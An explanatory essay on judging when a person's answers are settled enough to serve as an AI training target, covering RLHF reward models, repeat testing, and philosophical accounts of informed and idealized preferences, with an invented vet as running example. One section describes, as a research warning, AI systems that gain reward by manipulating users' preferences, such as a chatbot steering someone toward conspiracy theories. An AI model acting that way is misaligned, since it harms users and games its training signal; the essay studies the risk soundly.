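# Deciding when a person's preferences are settled enough to train an AI on

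## How a person's answers become a training target, and what "settled" can mean

Preference elicitation means getting a person to state or reveal what they prefer, through choices, ratings, rankings or an interview. Economists, pollsters and psychologists have done it for decades. AI developers do it because nobody can write a formula for a good reply to an open-ended question, but most people can pick the better of two replies. The developers use those picks to build a training target, which is the record or model of a person's preferences that they train an AI to satisfy.

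People sometimes answer the same question differently on another day, when it is worded differently, or after more thought. At some point the developer has to stop asking and treat the answers as final. For that purpose, a preference is settled when asking again, rewording the question or giving the person more time to think would not change it enough to alter what the AI should do. A settled preference can therefore still vary a fair amount.

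### From one choice to a trained system

A person's answers usually become a training target through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most descriptions of RLHF still follow the procedure that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether to take a job in another city, and the system writes two replies. Reply A asks about the user's family and savings before giving any advice; reply B recommends taking the job. A paid labeller reads both and clicks A. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

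Next comes the reward model, a second language model with an altered last layer, so that its output is a single score for any reply to any prompt. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two utilities into a probability of choice:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(uA - uB)))

The utilities uA and uB measure how strongly the person favours each reply. The probability that the person picks A depends only on the difference between them, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If uA is 1.2 and uB is 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. Equal utilities give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

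Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer knows which reply was chosen and needs the scores, so an optimiser adjusts the reward model until chosen replies tend to score above rejected ones. For each stored pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of P(chosen over rejected), which shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises further above the rejected one's but never reaches zero. A single click on A, taken alone, therefore fits best with an infinitely large gap between the scores. Only the other data and a short training run limit that gap. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly make just one pass over the comparisons, to avoid overfitting. A labeller who would choose A 99 times in 100 and one who would choose it 55 times in 100 can both leave the same record of one click on A.

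In the last stage, the system writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on human rankings for 33,000 prompts, but the 31,000 prompts in this stage had no human labels. The click on A now affects how the system answers questions the labeller never saw. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the system directly on the stored pairs, but any problems in the pairs still carry over to the system. AI systems now supply many of the comparisons, though according to Lambert the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

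Developers usually ask for each judgment only once. Ouyang and colleagues had just one contractor label each of most comparisons, because of cost. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often a labeller would give the same answer twice. Labellers also ranked between four and nine replies at a time, so one ranking could yield 36 comparisons, all subject to one person's mood at the time.

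Public datasets offer little help in judging whether a person's preferences are settled. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of labellers, reports that preference data with several labels per item and the labellers' identities intact are scarce. Where an item does have several labels, they tend to come from different people, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same person rarely rates the same output twice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes asking people only once as the standard approach for moral questions too.

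Asking once makes sense if the person had a fixed preference before the question came and the answer reports it. The Bradley-Terry formula allows answers to vary even when the preference is fixed. If two options differ in utility by 0.8, a labeller picks the higher-utility one 69% of the time, so two independent answers to the same question match only 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). Contradictory answers therefore don't by themselves refute the formula, but it doesn't account for changes in the utilities themselves. Lambert makes this point about reinforcement learning generally, which was designed with stable rewards in mind, whereas human preferences drift. Personalising the system does not remove the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that takes a user's currently inferred preferences as its target has a fixed point built in, just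 like one that follows a static list of values.

### What lies behind an answer

Psychologists who measure moods and traits have long had to deal with people who answer differently from week to week. One of their tools is latent state-trait theory, which Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman (2016), in *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, applied to the moods of 338 smokers before and after they quit. The theory splits each measurement into a stable trait, a deviation that belongs to the occasion, and random error. Carried over to preferences, it reads:

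answer = lasting preference + occasion effect + slip

An occasion effect is an influence, such as mood or fatigue, that shifts a person's answers in one session but not the next. A slip is a misreading or a stray click.

The labeller whose lasting preference favours reply A by 0.8 is tired on Thursday evening, and the shorter reply B gains 1.0 in appeal. The difference is now -0.2, and the chance of choosing A drops from 69% to 45%. Fatigue tilts every comparison that evening towards brevity, so collecting more of them that evening does not remove the bias. In its chapter on feedback data, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, instructions and interface design among the influences on human judgment.

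*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, a tutorial, explains that repeated measurements let an analyst separate the part of an answer that depends on the occasion from the part that lasts, without any record of what differed between the situations. The measurements need enough time between them, though. Mood deviations typically last at least a few hours, as Geiser and colleagues note, so a question repeated ten minutes later shares its occasion effect with the original. Asking again that soon can catch slips but not the effect of mood.

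The three-part split assumes that a person has a lasting preference and that it does not change. Neither is certain, so a changed answer can mean four different things.

It may be a slip: the labeller meant A and clicked B. More answers will average that away.

The person may have no preference on the matter but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the evidence back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many respondents gave close to random answers when asked the same political question again. In their own data, one labeller rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The average of those ratings, 53, does not describe any real preference.

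A person may also construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Reply A, with its questions about family and savings, looks considerate to someone who has just been thinking about a friend's divorce and evasive to someone who has just left a pointless meeting. Constructed preferences still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a labeller who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that a developer can defend training on that preference. They object when the answers vary with the wording or order of the options, because the AI should not learn from that variation.

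Finally, the person may have changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate change, where judgment develops with exposure and reflection, from arbitrary change due to tiredness or wandering attention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) divides legitimate change into two kinds. In the first, a person finds out what they wanted all along, so the later answer is a more accurate measure of the same target. In the second, the person's values change, by drift, by choice or through some transformation of the person, and the developer must choose between the old target and the new one.

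Ghafouri and colleagues grant that a noise model can include separate error rates for each labeller and each question, but they argue that the causes of inconsistent answers need different treatment. A developer should discard or downweight a non-attitude, but should respond to a constructed preference by asking better questions. That seems right. A more basic problem is that no model can identify the cause from the clicks alone. If a person chooses A on Monday and B on Friday, all four causes fit equally well, and telling them apart takes another kind of evidence, such as a rewording or a conversation. Averaging also works only where errors cancel, and they may not, since in one set of harm ratings the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Some comparisons may still be reliable, because Ghafouri and colleagues expect most preferences to be stable where one reply is clearly better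 than the other.

### Three senses of "settled"

People who call a preference settled may mean any of three things. Some mean that the person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. Others mean that the person keeps their choice after seeing an opposing argument or a conflict with their own earlier answers. A developer may mean only that they know the preference well enough for the decision at hand. The measure of "well enough" is expected loss, the average value lost by acting on current knowledge of a preference instead of exact knowledge.

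An invented case shows how much these can differ. Ruth runs a veterinary clinic and is helping to train an AI assistant that drafts messages to pet owners.

Asked how to deliver a bad prognosis, Ruth picks the blunt draft in all four sessions over two weeks. The developer then shows her that, on a related question, she chose to hold back survival odds until the owner asks for them. Ruth compares the two choices, withdraws the blunt one and cannot say what should replace it. She gave the same answer every time but abandoned it when she reconsidered, so the developer still does not know what the assistant should write, and this affects every message that delivers a bad prognosis.

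Ruth shows the opposite pattern on cost. In quick comparisons, she picks the draft that mentions the cost of treatment about half the time, mostly because she prefers shorter drafts late in the day. When she reviews her conflicting answers, she is firm that owners should hear about a large cost at the start, and she keeps that view after hearing the case against it. But the developer still cannot program the behaviour, because she has not worked out what counts as large, and half of the clinic's treatments cost between £80 and £400.

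Ruth switches between "Kind regards" and "Best wishes" as the sign-off from day to day, and she switches again when the developer points this out. Neither she nor the owners lose anything whichever one the assistant uses, so the developer can pick either.

Of the three, only knowing enough for the decision justifies stopping. Repetition and reconsideration are evidence for it, but neither is sufficient. Repetition in particular can make answers look better than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a labeller who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that reading every time. This labeller would score very well on a repeat test, but a developer who meant "emotionally supportive" would be training on the wrong thing.

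### What it costs to stop at the wrong time

Stopping too early builds an error into the system. The reward model extends the error to new prompts, and the optimiser then searches for replies that exploit it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a worse case they call reward lock-in. In their thought experiment, a developer fits a reward model to the present preferences of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, and then trains the chatbot to maximise that reward over long simulated conversations. If Charlie happens to endorse unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would otherwise have questioned them later. His early preferences then misdescribe what he would come to want, and training on them also makes him less likely to come to want it. *Constructive Alignment*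 (2026) raises the related worry that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

The opposite mistake is to never stop asking. One problem is that people get tired. Keswani and colleagues invited people to five sessions, each with 60 comparisons about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 (11%) completed all five. Those who stay to the end may also differ from those who leave, so a developer who keeps asking can end up with a less representative target. Older comparisons become less useful too, because comparisons work best on outputs from the model currently in training, and that model changes while the developer is still collecting answers.

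Asking people about a preference may also change it. Lambert lists as an open question whether labelling many examples shifts the labeller's own preferences. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These participants may have been forming a clearer principle through practice or taking a shortcut out of boredom, and their choices alone are not enough to tell which.

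The danger grows when the system that collects the answers also influences the person. Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and a system earns whatever reward Bob would give it at each moment. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory. After that Bob likes them, and each further one earns 100. Over more than two steps, the system earns the most by changing his preferences in this way. Continually updating the training target can therefore reward a system for making people easier to please, even though it seems more respectful than locking in their earlier preferences.

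Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. It makes sense to ask Ruth at most one question about her sign-off, but to take several sessions to learn how she gives bad news, because the assistant will repeat her approach with every frightened owner.

The developer first chooses which preferences count, because the answers a person gives today and their idealized preferences, those they would have under better conditions such as full information, call for different tests. The developer then asks the same question on another occasion and compares the result with how often people ordinarily repeat their answers. Next, the developer changes the wording or form of the question, then shows the person any conflicts in their answers and lets them revise. Knowing what these tests can detect, the developer can write a stopping rule, a condition for ending the elicitation that is set before it begins.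 Finally, the developer must choose what to train on when a person's answers keep changing.

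## Choosing which preferences count: present, informed or idealized

After Ruth withdrew her choice of the blunt draft, the developer had four identical answers that she no longer stood by. The developer could still train on them, since they were what she preferred on four separate days. Or it could try to work out what she would choose if she knew how owners take bad news, or what she would choose if she also had time to think the matter through. Four matching answers are good evidence of a present preference, but much weaker evidence of what Ruth would prefer with better information, because she had the same information all four times.

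Philosophers have argued about this choice for far longer than AI developers have. Most of their theories are forms of subjectivism, the view that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) stresses that, on this view, the desire makes the thing good rather than merely indicating that it is good. Subjectivists disagree about which desires are of the right sort.

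Many of the theories a developer might borrow from concern what is good for the person who has the desires, but Ruth is choosing how other people will be told that their dog is dying. Theories about value or reasons for action, such as those of David Lewis and Michael Smith, fit her case better than theories of well-being do.

### Present preferences

The simplest policy is to count what people prefer now. Ruth's current preference is settled once the developer has measured it well enough to distinguish it from slips and passing moods. This avoids having to guess what a wiser Ruth would choose, and it prevents anyone from overruling her on the basis of such a guess.

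People often want things because of false beliefs about them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. In one of Sobel's cases, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

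Fred clearly wanted the diamond, and only his belief about the boxes was in doubt. The philosopher Donald Hubin therefore proposes a modest repair, which keeps to present desires but counts only the intrinsic ones, meaning desires for things for their own sake. If someone gets what she asked for and is disappointed, Hubin takes that as a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire for it. This version suits a developer, who can check the beliefs behind a person's choices. If Ruth picks the blunt draft only because she thinks owners remember it better, the developer can find out whether they do and tell her.

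But many conflicts don't come from mistakes about how to reach a goal. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists eight people who seem to want the wrong thing, and only one of them plainly has a fact wrong about how to reach a goal. Another, Giovanni, believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and no further fact about suits or children determines which. Ruth's case is much the same. She chose bluntness about the prognosis and reticence about the odds. Both were present preferences, and the developer can't tell from either which should take priority.

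### Informed preferences

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a method, cognitive psychotherapy, for correcting people's desires without telling them what to value. A person repeatedly calls to mind the facts relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at the times when they matter, while nobody praises or condemns the desire. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

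Suppose an owner screamed at Ruth in her first year of practice when she mentioned euthanasia, and she has avoided the word ever since. Under Brandt's procedure, she would repeatedly call to mind the several hundred later conversations that went calmly. Brandt took this mechanism from the psychology of learning, where an aversion learned by association weakens once the association stops holding. Ruth's preference is final when going over the facts no longer changes it, so if her aversion shrinks, the developer should not train the assistant to avoid the word.

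Of the theories that look beyond present preferences, Brandt's comes closest to a procedure that a person could start right away. Its weakness is that a desire can survive the treatment because it is hard to change. If the owner frightened Ruth badly enough, her aversion might outlast any number of calm memories, and by Brandt's definition it would then be rational. Nobody can tell which desires will persist this way without running the treatment.

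In a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman doubted that a fact has a single ideally vivid representation. Ruth could read that one dog in five survives an operation, or she could watch a film of a dog that did. Both are accurate, but they may leave her with different preferences. Brandt then needs a reason beyond the fact itself to call one of them the proper way to take it in.

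In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton imagines an adviser who is the same person, but with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and no errors of reasoning. The preferences that count are those this adviser would want the actual person to have. These can differ from what the adviser would want for herself, because knowledge changes what people need. If Ruth knew everything about every drug, she would not need a dosage reminder in the assistant's drafts, but she would want the real Ruth, who forgets things at the end of a long day, to have one. In one of Railton's examples, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, which would make him feel worse, so his adviser would want him to want clear fluids instead. On this account, a preference is final when it matches the advice. As Norlin (1995) puts it, a person who asks what is good for her is asking what her fully informed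 self would have her pursue.

Norlin was reviewing Connie Rosati's attack on such theories, published that year. Rosati argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and she doubted that the opinions of someone so transformed would have any authority over the original person. She objected partly that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, even though her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those ideals belong among her motivations. If Ruth wants to be a vet who does not flinch, the adviser starts out with that wish as well as the flinching. The reply seems right, but it leaves open which of the two the adviser should act on.

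Rosati's other objection was that nobody could be the adviser. Velleman, Don Loeb and Sobel made similar objections. The adviser is supposed to have what Henry Sidgwick, in the nineteenth century, called a perfect forecast of each option, emotional as well as intellectual. Sobel's example is the first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many of their possible first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. Each experience changes how the adviser would experience some of the others, and the order determines which ones. Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life with no memory of the rest, then recover all the memories at the end. But the adviser would still have to weigh the lives with one temperament, and someone with a different temperament might weigh them differently.

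This objection is less of a problem for a developer than for the philosopher. To approve a sentence about a dog's kidneys, Ruth needs only the facts that could change her answer, not experience of every possible life. But the developer has to decide which facts those are, and Ruth will answer differently if she sees only the complaints from upset owners than if she also sees the letters of thanks.

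### Better judgment as well as better information

Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value a thing, in his sense, is to want to want it, and the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Ruth prefers short drafts late in the day, but she would rather not have that preference, so she doesn't value brevity in Lewis's sense. A developer can ask her whether she wants to prefer short drafts, but her answer would be final only if she had fully imagined what it would be like to send and receive them.

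Smith and Carlsmith both object that this kind of theory gives no reason to side with a desire about a desire when the other desire is stronger. If Ruth wants to soften bad news and also wishes she didn't want to, both are her desires. Her wish is still evidence, since people can often tell which of their impulses they regard as lapses. But a developer who always puts such wishes first is making a choice that Ruth may not have made.

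Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) argues that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has worked her desires into a coherent whole. Smith also claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. Tastes can be part of the circumstances, so vets can differ over whether they prefer "Kind regards", but any two fully rational vets faced with the same owner would have to agree on whether to give the odds. On this view, a preference is final if every fully rational person would share it in the same circumstances. Smith accepted that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind he describes. His evidence was that moral argument tends to bring people closer together.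 This gives his claim some support, but ordinary people who agree after an argument are far from fully rational, and they may agree because they are tired or polite.

People can at least attempt reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes calmly and with some confidence, and looks for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other until they fit. Norman Daniels (1979) defended a wider version, in which she also has to weigh rival principles and the background theories behind them. Otherwise she might only make her initial prejudices more consistent.

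Ruth could treat her two conflicting choices this way. She might try the principle that owners should get whatever they need for their next decision. The assistant would then give the diagnosis at once, and the odds when treatment comes up. If she accepts what that principle implies for her other cases, her preference is final for now. Rawls warned that a new case or argument can upset the equilibrium. It is also unclear how much a simple principle should count against a strong judgment. Carlsmith points out that physicists can ask which balance between simplicity and intuition has led to correct answers, but a subjectivist about value has no independent answers to check against.

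### Why better conditions should count at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked why subjectivists, who hold that desires make things valuable, should care what a person would desire under better conditions. He compared this to replacing a watch's battery. People do that because the correct time is independent of the watch, and a watch with a good battery tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Enoch concluded that subjectivists have no good reason to improve the desires and do it only to get answers they already believe are right.

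Sobel replied that there is something to track, namely what the option would be like, which is an ordinary fact and not a fact about value. He describes a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. This gives her a more accurate taste of each flavour, and the testers can do it without knowing or caring which flavour ought to win. A desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. Sobel also denies that people find informed desires alien. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good and don't feel that the advice imposes someone else's values.

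Enoch continued the exchange in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returning to the point that these theories rarely count all of a person's actual responses. In a talk on the dispute, Dorsey argued that both camps had overlooked how many purposes idealization can serve. Dorsey thinks subjectivism does require idealization, though not in the usual form.

Sobel's reply justifies showing Ruth how owners respond to each draft, because she then has a truer picture of what she is choosing between, but it doesn't justify counting only the answers of a calmer, kinder or more consistent Ruth, since those changes need not make her picture of the drafts more accurate. A developer who wants to filter her answers in that way needs another reason, and the obvious one is that Ruth asks for it. Enoch also conceded that his argument does little damage to subjectivists who propose a new way of talking about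 value and don't claim to describe the existing one. Developers are in roughly that position, because they are choosing a training target and don't need to report what the word "good" already means.

### The same arguments in two orders

Rosati and Sobel worried about the order of experiences. Arguments raise the same problem, and a small invented model shows how.

Ruth has withdrawn the blunt draft and is undecided about whether the assistant should state the survival odds at the start of a message. On a scale from -2 (firmly for waiting until the owner asks) to +2 (firmly for stating them at the start), she is at 0. She is about to hear an argument for each side. The argument for stating the odds is that an owner who learns them late has lost time for a second opinion. The argument for waiting is that an owner in shock cannot take in numbers and remembers only how cruel it felt to hear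 them.

Each argument moves Ruth 2 points toward its conclusion if she is neutral or already leans that way. If she leans the other way, it moves her only 0.5 points, because she treats it as an awkward exception to the view she already holds. Her position cannot go more than 2 points from neutral in either direction.

| Order in which Ruth hears the arguments | Start | After one | After both | After hearing both again |
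|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the odds, then waiting | 0 | +2 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Waiting, then stating the odds | 0 | -2 | -1.5 | -1.5 |

In one version, Ruth wants the assistant to state the odds, perhaps in gentler words, and in the other she wants it to wait until the owner asks. Each Ruth has heard everything and has a reply to the argument against her view. Each would repeat her answer next week, and would not change it if she went through both arguments again in the same order or if the developer showed her the opposing argument once more. The two preferences look equally settled, but they would produce different assistants.

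Without the discount, each argument would keep its full 2 points whatever Ruth already thought, and she would end at 0 in either order. So the order matters only when a person's existing view changes how much the next argument moves her. That seems fairly common in real life, but experiments are needed to find out how common it is for the questions that AI developers ask.

A developer can't detect this problem by studying Ruth alone, because she can hear each argument for the first time only once. The developer can detect it in a group of vets by giving half of them the arguments in one order and half in the other, then comparing the preferences they end up with. If the two halves differ, the training target depends partly on the order the developer chose.

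### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is the best-known attempt to make idealized preferences the goal of an AI. He proposed that a superintelligent system acting for all of humanity should aim at what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and if they had become more like the people they want to be and had spent longer growing up together. He meant this as a starting procedure that could replace itself, so that the programmers would not have to get everything right the first time.

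He gave three measures of how far such a prediction can be trusted. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, as when there is only a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would refuse the banana if given it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. If the distance is short, she would readily agree once someone explained. If it is medium, she would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious, and if it is long, she would find the wish incomprehensible.

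Yudkowsky expected some disagreement to disappear, because it rests on different guesses about facts or on poor reasoning. Where disagreement remains, his system weighs the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the system leaves the options open until people decide. If the uncertainty is too great, it leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts itself down rather than guessing. If the procedure gives no coherent answer, he would allow a limited search for a version that does, varying how far it extrapolates and trying two orders of evaluation. If that search fails, the finding is that humanity doesn't want anything coherent in this sense, and he forbids forcing an answer out of the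 procedure.

He also made it harder for the system to act on a wish than to hold back because of one. His example was an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He wrote that this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

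He acknowledged path dependence, noting that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own criterion. He was willing to accept any of them, as long as the result was a good place to live. That may be tolerable for someone who fears that the alternative is extinction, but it is less satisfactory for a developer who has two acceptable candidate assistants for Ruth and wants to know which one she wants.

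The paper gives no method for computing any of this. Yudkowsky described the central step as "something complicated" and said he was leaving out the technical side. But he also gave a rule for people acting on one another's behalf, which is more useful to today's developers than the full proposal. A helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too ready to overrule others for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that answer. Developers have the same weaknesses, as well as commercial interests, so they should follow the same rule.

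### Many idealized selves

Carlsmith's best guess about ethics had been something like the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. His 2021 essay explains why he came to doubt that any such version has final authority.

Carlsmith compares people with an imagined robot whose code has a slot that reads "maximise paperclips". Its designers could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then check that the slot was unchanged. As far as he can tell, people have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs that idealization is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. So nobody can check whether idealization has preserved a person's values, because there was no definite set beforehand to compare with the result.

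Carlsmith then asks which processes count. He imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but would regard it as an insight after reading it. If full information includes the novel, the altruist's idealized self is an egoist. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with complete information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something for which ordinary humans have no concept, and it tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

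The facts alone don't determine the right process for idealizing a person's preferences, or why a calm hour should count for more than a passionate one. Using the process that the person currently favours is also unreliable, because people are often torn about which to choose, and their choice may depend on what they ate for breakfast or which books they read first. Using the process that the idealized self would favour is circular, because defining that self already requires a process. Nor is it enough that the idealized self approves of how it came about, since someone who has been thoroughly brainwashed may be grateful for it.

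Carlsmith also worries that he can find no natural point at which to stop idealizing. Suppose someone defines his values as whatever ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith immediately wants to ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking, since any limit seems to leave room for a mistake.

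The main reply is that the processes might all lead to the same place. Carlsmith grants this, and his argument doesn't rule it out. It shows only that if they diverge, no further fact determines which one is right. He also thinks that partial agreement would be valuable. Hardly any of his possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. But he gives up the idea that his idealized self can make his decisions for him. He treats such selves as advisers he is free not to follow, even if they all agree. When a friend was distressed at the thought that his own idealized self might turn out to be a Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow it.

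This seems the right attitude for a developer to take toward predictions about what people would want on reflection. The two Ruths in the model disagree about when to give the odds, but neither would let the assistant invent them. The developer can train the assistant not to invent odds and ask the actual Ruth when it should give them. The developer should also be slow to override views she already holds firmly. Further reflection may help her on questions where she has no view, but where she has a firm one, an arbitrary process could take away something she cares about.

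### What a developer can observe

Each account suggests something a developer can look for in real people, even though nobody can observe a fully informed adviser or a fully rational vet.

| Account | What a developer can observe | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Choices on several days, and disappointment with the results | Which of two conflicting present preferences should win |
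| Brandt | Whether a desire weakens as the person goes over the facts | Whether other facts, or another way of presenting them, would weaken it |
| Railton | Whether correct information changes the choice | What the adviser would say |
| Lewis | Whether the person wants to have the preference | Whether she has fully imagined the option |
| Smith | Whether people agree more after they learn the facts and argue | Whether fully rational people would agree |
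| Rawls and Daniels | Conflicts between judgments and principles, and how the person resolves them | Whether the next case will upset the result |
| Yudkowsky | Whether the person agrees with a reading of her wishes once someone explains it | Her wishes at a medium or long distance |

The observations in the middle column can show that a person has not reached the end point, but not that she has. If Ruth changes her choice after reading owners' letters, her earlier choice was not an informed one. If she keeps it, she may be fully informed, or the letters may have left out something that would have changed her mind. Brandt comes closest to offering a sign of completion, since a desire that has stopped changing looks finished, but both Ruths in the model had stopped changing too.

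A developer who adopts idealized preferences as the standard knows which way to push the questions but not when to stop. Using present preferences lets the developer stop, but too early for anyone who is misinformed or whose choices conflict. For most training, the most defensible target is what a person prefers after she has seen the facts most likely to change her answer and the conflicts among her own choices, as long as she agrees with the developer's reading of the result. Predictions about what she would prefer beyond that point are better used as warnings. For example, if the developer can foresee that Ruth would regret having the assistant hide a prognosis, that is a reason to ask her again before the assistant hides it, but it doesn't justify answering for her.

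## Asking the same question again: how to design and calculate a repeat test

Whichever preferences a developer counts, it needs to know whether people would give the same answers next week, and the direct way to find out is to ask them again. A repeat test measures test-retest reliability, which is how consistently a person answers the same questions on different occasions. Answers can also match by chance. Ruth picked the blunt draft in all four of her sessions, but a vet who tossed a coin in every session would give four matching answers one time in eight.

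### How long to wait

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, set out three conditions for a repeat test. Nothing relevant may happen between the two rounds, the person must not remember the first round, and the people who drop out in between must be equally changeable to those who stay.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. If Ruth sees a message about a Labrador's tumour again the next day, she may recognise it and repeat her answer. After six months she will have forgotten it, but by then an owner may have complained about her bluntness, so a different answer may reflect a real change of mind. Valera warns in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* that a gap of one or a few days can make a test look more reliable than it is, while a gap of several months can make it look less reliable. One or two weeks is a sensible default for questions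 like Ruth's. The developer can also ask her at the end whether anything has changed her mind.

Another option is to hide the repeat inside a single session. Jenke and King adapted a design from *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, by Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues. People answer a question, then several similar ones, then the first one again. None of the 9,472 people who took the original surveys mentioned seeing a question twice. But these questions offered a choice between two profiles with long lists of attributes, which are easy to forget. The question about Ruth's Labrador would need more questions before the repeat, preferably about other dogs with tumours.

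Repeating a question in the same session can't replace repeating it later, because it can't show whether a person's answers are consistent from one occasion to another. *Recent Proposals to Estimate Transient Error Within the Classical Test Theory Tradition* points out that coefficient alpha, the most popular estimate of reliability, has the same limitation.

Repeats within a session and repeats weeks later are most useful together. Suppose Ruth changes 6 answers in 100 within a session and 15 in 100 after two weeks. Slips and momentary wavering can explain the 6, and they would still occur two weeks later. The other 9 probably come from an occasion effect or a real change of mind. If both rates were 6, the developer could collect extra answers in one sitting and lose little.

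### Which questions to repeat, and how to hide them

A developer should repeat some easy questions and some close calls. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated six choices about who should receive a kidney across up to ten sessions in two weeks. They expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the choices and expected the other three to divide people. Repeating only easy questions would make people look more reliable than they are, while repeating only close calls would make them look less reliable than they are on most of the data. Easy questions also help to identify people who have stopped reading. Among the close calls, the developer should favour those that affect what the assistant does, so Ruth should see the prognosis drafts again before the sign-offs.

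A developer with room for 60 repeats can ask six questions ten more times each or 60 questions once more each. Repeating six questions would show which of those answers change, but six questions can't represent a dataset of thousands. It is usually better to use most of the repeats on different questions and the rest to ask a few questions many times.

Boerstler and colleagues hid the repeats by switching the two patients between left and right, shuffling the order of their features, and mixing the repeated questions with dozens of random ones. Switching sides also exposes a labeller who always clicks the left-hand option. That labeller would look perfectly consistent if the layout stayed the same, but would change every answer when the options swapped places. The wording should stay the same, because a new wording tests something else.

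It also helps to let people say they have no preference. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) describes a 1978 experiment that asked people where they stood between liberal and conservative. When the interviewer offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% gave it, compared with 4.7% when the interviewer didn't. Without that option, more people who have no preference will pick an answer anyway, and some will pick a different one on the repeat and seem to have changed their minds.

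Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. This is reasonable, but the result describes only attentive sessions, so a developer who filters the repeat test this way has to filter the training data the same way.

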